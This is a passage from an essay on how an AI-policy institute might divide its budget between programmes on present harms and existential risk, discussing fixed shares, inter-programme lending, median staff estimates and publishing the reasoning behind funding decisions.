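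Fixed shares suit an institute that has no agreed ranking of priorities. If Ruth's programme gets 30% of the budget for five years and Anders's gets 70%, neither of them has to justify their programme every spring. The drawback is that the institute can't easily respond to new evidence. With logarithmic returns, an institute that should be spending 40% on present harms but spends 30% loses about as much value as if it had cut its whole budget by 2%. If it should be spending 60%, the loss is equivalent to a cut of about 17%. The staff could easily waste more than 2% of their time arguing about the smaller error, but the larger one is worth correcting before the five years are over.

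The programmes could also lend to each other. If a whistleblower gives Ruth's team the records of a national benefits system, Anders's team could lend it $1 million this year and get the money back later. Open Philanthropy considered similar deals so that a worldview could get more money when it had unusually good opportunities by its own standards.

The size of an equal share depends on how someone counts the programmes, so equal shares may look more neutral than they are. Suppose an institute gives half its money to present harms and half to existential risk. If the director splits existential risk into loss of control and engineered pandemics, and again funds each programme equally, the share for present harms falls from a half to a third. Open Philanthropy's follow-up named three worldviews as particularly salient, and Coefficient Giving now lists four. An equal share for each would have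 fallen from 33% to 25% just because the list grew.

Such choices are easier to challenge when an organisation publishes its reasons. In its follow-up, Open Philanthropy considered asking all interested staff to estimate the key numbers, discussing their differences, and then summarising the main disagreements and the median estimates. The funders behind Good Ventures, the foundation it advised, would make the final decision.

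Median estimates can imply a budget that most people don't want. Suppose Ruth and Anders keep their estimates from the table, and their colleague Miriam thinks audits are three times as important and three times as effective as deception research. The median is then 3 for both importance and effectiveness, and the product implies a 9-to-1 split, which gives audits $9 million of the $10 million. But Ruth and Anders, two of the three, both want audits to get $3 million. The institute should therefore publish everyone's preferred budget next to the medians.

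Candour also has drawbacks. The audit team may lose donors if the institute publishes Ruth's estimate that the team's work is only a seventh as effective. Staff who know this may adjust their estimates to protect their programme, or a director may choose a budget first and find reasons for it afterwards. Outsiders can check for this if Ruth also publishes what would make her move money, such as a trial in which agencies ignored nine out of ten audits. If the trial has that result and the budget doesn't change, they will know that she left out some of her reasons.
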